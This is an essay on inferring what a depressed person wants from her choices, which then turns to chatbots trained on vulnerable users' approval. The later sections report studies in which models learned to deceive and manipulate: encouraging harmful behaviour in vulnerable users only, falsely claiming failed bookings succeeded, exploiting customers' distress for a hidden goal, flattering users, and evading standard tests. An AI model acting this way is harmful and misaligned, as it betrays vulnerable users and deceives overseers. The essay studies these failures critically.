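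They also give an example of what an observer could learn by looking beyond behaviour. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the unlikely hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations. But if an observer could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards and called because they were good, the observer could reasonably conclude that she wanted the money. The observer would still have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

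The reply rules out the absurd planners, but both planners in the dispute about Ana's acceptance bias are sensible. People often find going out exhausting, and depression often stops people from doing things they would enjoy. Examining how Ana decides would help if K came from a false belief, such as that nobody at dinner will speak to her. If K came from fatigue caused by depression, the observer would still have to decide whether to count the fatigue as a drawback of going out or as part of what impairs her.

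Deciding that K is an impairment would not settle what an assistant may do about it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system that only maximises a person's reward has a reason to take control whenever she pursues that reward badly. They admit that their model does not yet capture self-determination. On Groll's account, Ana's refusal can bind other people even if they have divided K correctly.

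### Models that are nearly right

In practice, designers avoid the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, usually by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational. The algorithm then produces a reward function even if the assumption is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward function is still well defined in that case, but may not be the person's own.

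*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations of how much such mistakes matter. When the observer knew a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes made her reward function harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming she was Boltzmann-rational impaired the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see as far as a better one. An observer who assumed she had considered both concluded that the nearby reward must be nearly as good or better.

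Depression may cause similar errors if it makes people less willing to wait. Suppose therapy would make Ana worse off by 5 this week and better off by 1 a week for the next 20 weeks. If γ is 0.95 per week, the benefits are worth about 12.2 today and she should start. If γ is 0.75, they are worth 3.0 and she will refuse. An observer who sees her refuse, and assumes that γ is 0.95 and that she takes the better option, will conclude that the benefit is less than 0.41 a week, when it is actually 1.

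That observer's model was badly wrong, but even a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to give a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one under the usual models. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

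An observer can move inferred reward from one time to another without changing the predicted behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behavioural data can rule out such transfers. The transfers are harmless if the observer uses the right discount factor, because the amounts cancel, but not if it is wrong. Suppose Ana's discount factor, γ, is 0.9 per day, and she declines a dinner that is worth 0.5 less to her than staying at home. An observer who assumes 0.89 could explain this by supposing that dinner is 89.5 worse than home on Friday but makes Saturday 100 better, since −89.5 + 0.89 × 100 = −0.5. With her real discount factor, the same figures give −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = +0.5, which wrongly implies that she should have gone.

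This story about a dinner is implausible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, in that one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Designers could exclude such far-fetched reward functions, but they would have to be confident that they had not also excluded the true one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. In the simplest case, Ana is almost indifferent between going to dinner and staying at home. She accepts 51 percent of the time if dinner is worth 0.04 more to her than staying at home, and 49 percent if it is worth 0.04 less. An observer could easily confuse the two. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that don't affect choices, such as a bonus she receives whatever she does.

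Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that tiny errors in the model of the person can lead to huge errors in the inferred reward function, but only by inventing a person whose biases affect exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under an assumption that excludes such people, they prove that

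expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (error in the model of the person),

where c is larger when a person's choices distinguish more sharply between possible reward functions. The assumption is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Improving the model then lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be. In experiments with simple grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and real players, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

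Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false, and do not establish how often their other assumption holds. They also criticise the use of squared error to compare reward functions. Multiplying every reward by ten produces a large error even though the ranking stays the same. If the rewards are very small, reversing their signs produces only a small error even though it reverses the ranking.

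In the acceptance example, both sides are partly right. An observer who leaves out K misjudges the value of an outing by exactly K. If K is −0.1, an outing worth 0.85 appears to be worth 0.75, which does little harm. An outing worth 0.05 appears to be worth −0.05, which reverses the ranking, but Ana seems to lose only 0.05 from the mistake. However, these values are in units of noise. If her choices are very erratic, 0.05 units may be a large loss, and the observer can't tell from her choices how erratic they are.

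Skalse and Abate (2023) state exactly when an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will still identify the best actions. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the best one must always be the most likely. If K is −0.5 and an outing is worth 0.85, Ana accepts 59 percent of the time, and the observer correctly concludes that going is better for her. If K is −1.69, she accepts only 30 percent of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that declining is better. A mild acceptance bias therefore misleads the observer only about outings that are slightly good for her, but a severe one can also mislead the observer about those that would benefit her most.

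## What further evidence or assumptions would let an AI weigh such choices?

Designers could keep an acceptance bias from misleading an AI by building the bias into its model of Ana, but they would first need to know which bias she has.

### Naming the bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and give too much weight to the present. In the model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1 and a step is a day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

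This could explain why Ana accepts Friday's dinner on Monday but refuses it on Friday. Suppose the effort of dinner is worth −3 to her on the night, and feeling less alone is worth +5 the next day. With k at 1, dinner is worth −3/5 + 5/6 = +0.23 to her on Monday, so she says yes. At six on Friday it is worth −3 + 5/2 = −0.5, so she says no. An observer who knows how she discounts can undo the discounting and conclude that dinner is worth −3 + 5 = +2 to her.

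The algorithm considers many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and noise, and gives more weight to those that make the observed behaviour likely. In one test, a person ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which she reached by a long detour that avoided the doughnut shop. A model that leaves out impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed. This match is weak evidence, because the judges' figure has a margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split.

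Their other experiments are more convincing. They told 120 people that the person knew the area, and showed them earlier trips suggesting that she liked the café. These judges thought temptation best explained both the detour and a walk towards the café that ended at the doughnut shop. Other judges, who weren't given that background, more often suggested false beliefs or a simple preference, and the model's three most likely explanations were also theirs. But people are used to explaining everyday choices such as where someone eats lunch. Judges who have never been depressed might misread a depressed person in the same way as the model does, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

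Two biases on the designers' list can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Ana doesn't discount the future, but forgets on Monday how tired she is by Friday. She expects dinner to take 3 units of effort, when it will take 6, and the benefit is 5. She accepts on Monday because −3 + 5 = +2, and refuses on Friday because −6 + 5 = −1. In this case, her refusal on Friday is right. A friend could test this explanation by reminding her on Monday how she felt last Friday. If she still says yes, forgetfulness becomes a less likely explanation.

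People sometimes restrict their own later options, as with the detour to the café. If Ana asks a friend on Monday to collect her at six on Friday, she probably expects to feel like refusing and hopes she won't refuse. Her request is better evidence of what is good for her than a simple yes, but such choices can still mislead, because people also restrict their options for reasons other than resisting temptation. A depressed woman may delete her friends' numbers because she believes she is a nuisance, and a woman with a controlling partner may give up her car to avoid arguments.

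### Learning the bias from behaviour

Since nobody can list every bias, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then searched for the reward function that best explained her behaviour given that planner. Any reward function can explain her behaviour if paired with some planner, so they had to assume that she plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either she is close to optimal or the designers already know what she wants in some tasks.

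Their simulated people moved around grids with rewards and penalties. Some were rational, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also had random noise in their choices. The table shows the average share of the possible reward that a system earned for them by pursuing the reward function it had inferred.

| What the system assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
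|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, the system earned 98.1 percent for a rational person, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. For a person who gave in to temptation, the exact calculation earned 96.1 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for the network. But it earned only 8.7 percent for someone who was rational apart from random noise. The researchers conclude that designers need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about particular biases.

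Knowing the reward of one option would be very useful for estimating Ana's bias. Suppose everyone, including Ana, agrees that lunch with her sister is worth +0.85 in units of noise, yet she accepts only 30 percent of the time. Her acceptance bias K must then be about −1.7. If she accepts 20 percent of dinners, the value of dinner plus K is −1.39, so dinner is worth about +0.3 if her bias is the same for both. If K were only −1 for dinner, perhaps because she finds old friends less daunting, dinner would be worth about −0.4.

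The other assumptions also fit her poorly. The choices of someone with a severe acceptance bias aren't close to optimal. Two Friday dinners with the same friends are very similar tasks, but she may plan differently for the second if she has become depressed in between.

### When a bias reveals more

*Human irrationality* showed in simulations that a wrong model of someone's biases can lead to large errors in inferring what they value. It also found that biases can make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would, if the observer models them correctly. In one simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars however much he valued speed, while a short-sighted driver who valued speed enough tried to overtake by going off the road. An observer choosing among four reward functions gained about half of the information it lacked about which one was right from the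 most short-sighted driver, and almost none from the one who planned furthest ahead.

An acceptance bias can have the same effect. Suppose a concert is worth 3 to Ana and a weekend with her sister is worth 5. With no bias, she would accept 95 percent of the concerts and 99 percent of the weekends, and an observer would need many invitations to notice the difference. If K is −4, she accepts 27 percent of the concerts and 73 percent of the weekends, so the observer can easily tell which she prefers. But if K is −10, she accepts fewer than 1 percent of either, and the observer learns very little.

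The observer needs a precise model to get the full benefit, but in many of the simulations, knowing just the type of bias worked better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. That assumption was sometimes so misleading that the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour. An assistant with only a model of healthy choosers might likewise do better to draw no conclusions from a depressed person's refusals.

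### Comparing choices across states

A person in a passing state may want different things or pursue the same things differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that what people want stays the same while how far they plan ahead varies from moment to moment. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method predicted the next action correctly 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 percent in the overtaking task, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. The model's measures of foresight also correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

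*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It estimates a driver's motives afresh for a single instant, to capture what it calls "momentary lapses in judgment". If Ana refuses dinner on a bad Friday, Kim and colleagues' method would attribute the refusal to shorter foresight, while this one would infer that she wants different things that evening. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour, so better predictions don't show which is right.

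The same difficulty arises when an observer compares Ana's choices over a longer period. Suppose she accepts 70 percent of outings when she is well and 30 percent when she is depressed. The value of an outing plus K has fallen from +0.85 to −0.85, but the observer can't tell from her choices whether only K changed or whether she no longer enjoys the outings. Knowing how much she enjoys the ones she still attends would help to distinguish the two, but the observer has to ask her.

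### Two systems in one user

An impulse can also conflict with a considered choice within minutes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, whose preferences count as her real ones. After each video or post, system 1 makes her continue with probability p, whether or not she still wants to. System 2 remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If she visits at all, then on average

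session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

welfare gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she consumes after she has had enough. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
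| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that sees only session length can't distinguish the last two rows, even if it wants to make her happy. If it makes the content even harder to stop using, her sessions grow to 10 items and she gains nothing from them. If they grow longer than that, she quits, because system 2 controls whether she visits and she would expect to be worse off for visiting. Her choice to open the app is therefore better evidence that she benefits than her choice to stay on it.

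But the model assumes the reflective system is reliable, and depression can distort considered choices too. Session length also doesn't depend on W. If her partner has driven her friends away, the rest of her evening might be worth only 0.2 per item. The session in the last row would then be worth 8.2 more to her than the alternative, but that advantage would reflect her isolation and wouldn't prove the platform's quality.

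### Beliefs and words

An assistant that could infer Ana's beliefs as well as her wishes would be better able to tell whether her refusal rests on a mistake. *MindZero* (2026) describes a system that does this while a person acts, so that it can offer help before she asks. It relies on Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs and goals | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | beliefs and goals) × P(beliefs and goals).

*AutoToM* (2025) automatically proposes a model of the relevant beliefs and goals and adjusts it to the situation. Rawat and Rust also describe models in which attention takes effort, which might describe the choices of someone too depressed to concentrate.

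Suppose an assistant thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, Ana wants company but expects a cold welcome. In the second, she expects a warm welcome but wants to be alone. She then asks a friend whether she would be in the way. If she would ask this with probability 0.4 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, the probability that she wants company rises from 0.5 to 0.89. The friend can also answer her question, which may help her more than any inference the assistant makes.

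What people say can also show an observer which features of a situation matter to them. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug and adds an instruction such as "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstrated route with the shortest one to work out what the robot should avoid. It also marks which parts of the scene are relevant, and training then makes the reward function less dependent on the others. The method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

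If Ana explains that she dislikes the noise and not the company, an assistant using this method could learn to suggest a walk. But suppose her partner reads her messages, so she says that her refusals have nothing to do with him. The training would then teach the assistant to ignore whether he is at home, which may be the real reason she refuses. Hwang and colleagues still assume that people are noisily rational, so their method would not correct for an acceptance bias.

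### Predicted happiness

An observer could ask Ana which option would make her happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. People's choices matched their predictions about their own happiness or satisfaction 83 percent of the time. The rate ranged from below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the question and who was answering, and was lowest for scenarios that resembled important decisions in students' lives.

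The mismatches between what people chose and what they expected to make them happier were systematic. When choosing, people gave extra weight to a sense of purpose, their family's happiness, social status and control over their lives. They also chose the better-paid option more often than they expected it to make them happier. An observer should therefore not treat every mismatch as a mistake.

Depression may also have produced her prediction, and the prediction's agreement with her choice can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose her refusal and her prediction of a miserable evening are each four times as likely if the dinner would be bad for her as if it would not. If the two were independent, together they would raise the probability that the dinner is bad for her from 0.5 to 0.94. But if she refuses because of the prediction, the refusal adds no evidence beyond the prediction, and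 the probability should be 0.80.

Reports of present happiness have a related problem. One question that Benjamin and colleagues adapted asks whether people felt happy for much of the past week, and a widely used depression questionnaire has a similar one. A depressed person's "no" may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether her job, her partner or her illness is the cause, or which option would help.

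### Combining choices with feelings

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) combine choices with reports of feelings to address the problem of the man who shares a prize out of guilt. They prove that his choices alone cannot reveal how much he values the money itself, even if an economist lets him choose which choices to face and adds more layers of such choices. Whatever value he is assumed to place on the money, some assumption about how he feels about choosing predicts the same behaviour.

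The researchers therefore ask people what feelings they associate with each option, and use their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. They then ask about the feelings that follow when somebody else makes the decision, and apply the same weights to those. Because they use choices to weigh guilt against enjoyment, they don't have to rely on what each person means by "happy".

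In an online experiment, 2,800 people divided small sums with a partner, typically choosing between $2 each and $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. In other rounds a computer decided. Participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, happiness, overall satisfaction, and sense of fairness and unfairness. Combined using estimated weights, these ratings indicated that people were better off with the same division when the computer had chosen it, especially if it was unequal. Their own choices therefore exaggerated how much they gained from equal divisions, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of equal and unequal divisions. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction alone did not capture everything that mattered to them.

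The method could help a depressed chooser because it doesn't assume that her forecasts are accurate. Suppose we infer from Ana's choices that she weights enjoyment at +1 and dread at −1. She expects dinner to bring 2 units of enjoyment and 4 of dread, for a score of −2, so she stays at home, which she scores at 0. If she goes once and reports 5 units of enjoyment and 1 of dread, dinner scores +4 with the same weights. An observer can then say that her refusals were mistaken by her own priorities.

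This works only if the relation between what Ana feels and what she reports is stable. Bernheim and colleagues tested their estimates across different games, but Ana might rate the same feeling 2 when depressed and 4 when well. Her choices also reveal little about her priorities if she refuses everything regardless of how she expects to feel. The method assumes that only feelings ultimately matter to her, which an objective-list theorist would reject. And if her partner threatens to sulk if she goes out, the method will correctly find that going out fills her with dread, and will favour staying in, unless someone also asks how she would feel if he didn't object.

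### Asking how it went

Ana's rating of a dinner the next morning, or months later, avoids the errors in her forecasts, but she can only rate the dinners she attended. Suppose she goes on her better days and rates those dinners 7 out of 10, compared with 5 for an evening at home. On her worse days, when she refuses, she might have rated the same dinner 3. An assistant that used the 7 to persuade her to go every week would then make her bad days worse.

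A fairer comparison would leave Ana's outings partly to chance. With her agreement, a friend could offer to collect her on randomly chosen Fridays. Suppose she goes out on 50 percent of those Fridays and 30 percent of the others, and her average rating of the evening, whether or not she goes out, is 5.4 on Fridays with an offer and 5.0 on the rest. If the offer affects her only by getting her out of the house, the extra outings improved her evenings by 0.4/0.2 = 2 points on average. She would have refused these outings without the offer, and they are the ones in dispute.

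If her ratings typically vary by about 2 points from week to week, it would take nearly 800 Fridays, or 15 years, to detect that difference reliably. Researchers could combine results from many people with depression, but they would learn about the average person rather than Ana. The offer could also pressure her if she felt unable to decline it. If an assistant made the offers and learned from her ratings, it might learn to influence those ratings, as Alice's assistant did by soothing her.

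## What happens when AI systems learn from the approval of vulnerable users?

Commercial chatbots already learn partly from users' ratings, and some of the people who supply them are depressed, isolated or in crisis.

### From ratings to rewards

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

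probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, applied to answers instead of evenings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her friends have invited her to dinner, probably out of pity. The chatbot could tell her she deserves a quiet night at home (answer A) or ask why she thinks it is pity (answer B). If 75 percent of raters prefer A, it will score about 1.1 higher than B, even if B would have done her more good. Like revealed preference, the method treats what someone approves of now as a proxy for what is good for the user. When the raters are paid staff, the person choosing is not the person whose welfare is at stake.

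According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers now also train models on artificial examples based on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

Companies can also learn from what users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. To select some of the training examples, Meta also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the largest gain in engagement depth was 19.4 percent. But someone who keeps typing at two in the morning because she can't sleep also counts as engaged. Her longer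 sessions may mean that the chatbot helps her or that she finds it hard to stop, as in the model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective system.

### Targeting two percent of users

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it has the user's messages and can adapt its answer to them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users supply the ratings. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

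The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering and agreed with extreme political views.

In that first experiment, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour if it pleased them. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only a minority of users do this. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when they were not described as gullible.

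Some invented approval rates show why training can lead to this.

| What the model does | Vulnerable users who approve | Other users who approve | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful behaviour | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users' harmful behaviour | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The last policy has the highest approval rate by just over one percentage point, which is enough for training to favour it. Most users are eight times as likely to approve after good advice as after harmful encouragement, but the 2 percent who are vulnerable are three times as likely to approve after harmful encouragement. A developer who pools all users will find a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of good advice and conclude that approval is excellent evidence of it, even though approval from vulnerable users is evidence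 of harmful encouragement.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying and instead start discouraging the user from travelling, which is harder to notice.

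The experiment shows what training may do if a few real users reward bad advice. It cannot show how many would, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward it. The models were also small by current standards, although the same problems appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues with real raters, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether the models' answers were correct.

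Later research has examined how models treat a customer's vulnerability when a company gives them a hidden goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models which of two options they would recommend to a customer, then instructed them to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, the model gave her lack of money as a reason to accept it.

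Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open models, the goal increased exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for poor customers than financially comfortable ones. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, so developers can apparently prevent this behavior.

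An instruction caused this result, not training on approval, so it doesn't confirm the mechanism that Williams and colleagues studied. But it does show that models can use a weakness that a customer discloses against them without special training. Users' ratings might not reveal this behavior. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option by a factor of five to eight. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

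### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The update also weakened the main reward signal, according to another OpenAI passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

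This is the best-known case of the problem in a real product, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI thought the combination might be to blame.

The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days. A model that behaved badly only with the most impressionable users would be harder to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 2 percent of them would have been 10 million people.

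### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, from one week in December 2025, for harmful patterns. They asked whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the model's, or lead her to act against her own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

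Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, and the risk rose with the user's vulnerability. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to partners or family members that users sent and immediately regretted.

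The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three risks, conversations with at least a moderate risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when the transcript indicated that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret. Users can give a low rating when they have noticed a mistake, but someone whom Claude has convinced that her family is spying on her may give a high one because she believes the claim and is grateful for it.

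These figures cover everyone who left a rating, not vulnerable users in particular. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some people may also want to defer to an adviser, and would still want to after more thought.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. Careful preference training therefore seems safer than training directly on thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

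### Relief tonight and loneliness next month

A lonely person may approve of a chatbot because it makes her feel better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely afterwards than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so the chatbot didn't cause all of the week's improvement. The immediate relief still seems real, and a user who gives a thumbs-up may be reporting it accurately.

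The effects of longer use are harder to assess. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but saw other people slightly less. Because everyone used a chatbot, the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

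Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The study was randomised, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this result, its most quoted, is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised comparison would be. A bad month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to chat. Most participants also showed little emotional dependence, so the study provides little evidence about people who already rely heavily on a chatbot.

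The assigned topics give somewhat better evidence. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer training a model to reduce loneliness might therefore prefer different conversations from a developer training it to reduce dependence.

People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. Measuring only engagement would not have shown how much use it took for the benefits to disappear.

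### How many users are in crisis?

About one in 300 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 300,000 such conversations daily. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share seemed to have a heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so each group would include about 1.2 million people.

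The two companies' figures are not comparable. Anthropic's researchers counted conversations and included many kinds of crisis, while OpenAI counted people and looked for specific signs. Someone in crisis may start many conversations in a week, so one in 300 conversations does not necessarily mean one in 300 users.

Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are in crisis, and a classifier detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 0.235 percent of all users, and more than two in five of those flagged will not be in crisis. It will also miss anyone who hides her distress, as Ana might if her partner reads her messages.

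Vulnerable users made up a growing share of the conversations that users rated during 2025. Sharma and colleagues warn that this may not mean people were struggling more. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or users with ordinary complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the model improved.

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that up to one in eight teenagers in the United States have turned to chatbots for mental health support. This figure doesn't measure how many are in danger. They also point out that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, so a label that was right at the start may be wrong by the end.

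### What developers say their models should do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish and revise documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests. It may let users rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, but it should not flatter them, encourage isolation, moralise or be paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only them, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice.

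OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec rules out flattery and discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's broader, long-term goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect their decision.

The two approaches would often lead to the same answer. If Ana has told a chatbot that she misses her friends and now asks it to write a refusal, either model could mention what she said earlier and then write the message. The approaches differ more in what they treat as her longer-term interest. OpenAI's rule refers to her goals, which she may have stated. Anthropic's test of reliance refers to what she would endorse on reflection, which resembles the purified preferences that Infante and colleagues criticise. Ana's judgment may depend on when she reflects, because on Monday she may regret leaving her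 refusals to a chatbot and on Friday she may be glad of the help.

Sharma and colleagues think that in an acute crisis, immediate safety should come before supporting a user's independence. But according to Saltz and Leibowicz, the industry has not agreed on how to recognise suicidal thoughts, what a good response is or when to bring in a human. A model may also fail to follow a written principle, particularly if part of its training rewards something else.

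### Training on what happens later

Developers could instead reward models for what happens to users after the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. They accept that training on immediate approval works well for tasks such as coding, where users can soon tell whether an answer was good. It works badly for advice about relationships or difficult decisions, where an answer can please someone at first but harm them over several months.

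In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the model suggests the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is unreasonable, and she likes all of them, but together they may keep her from facing the situation for weeks.

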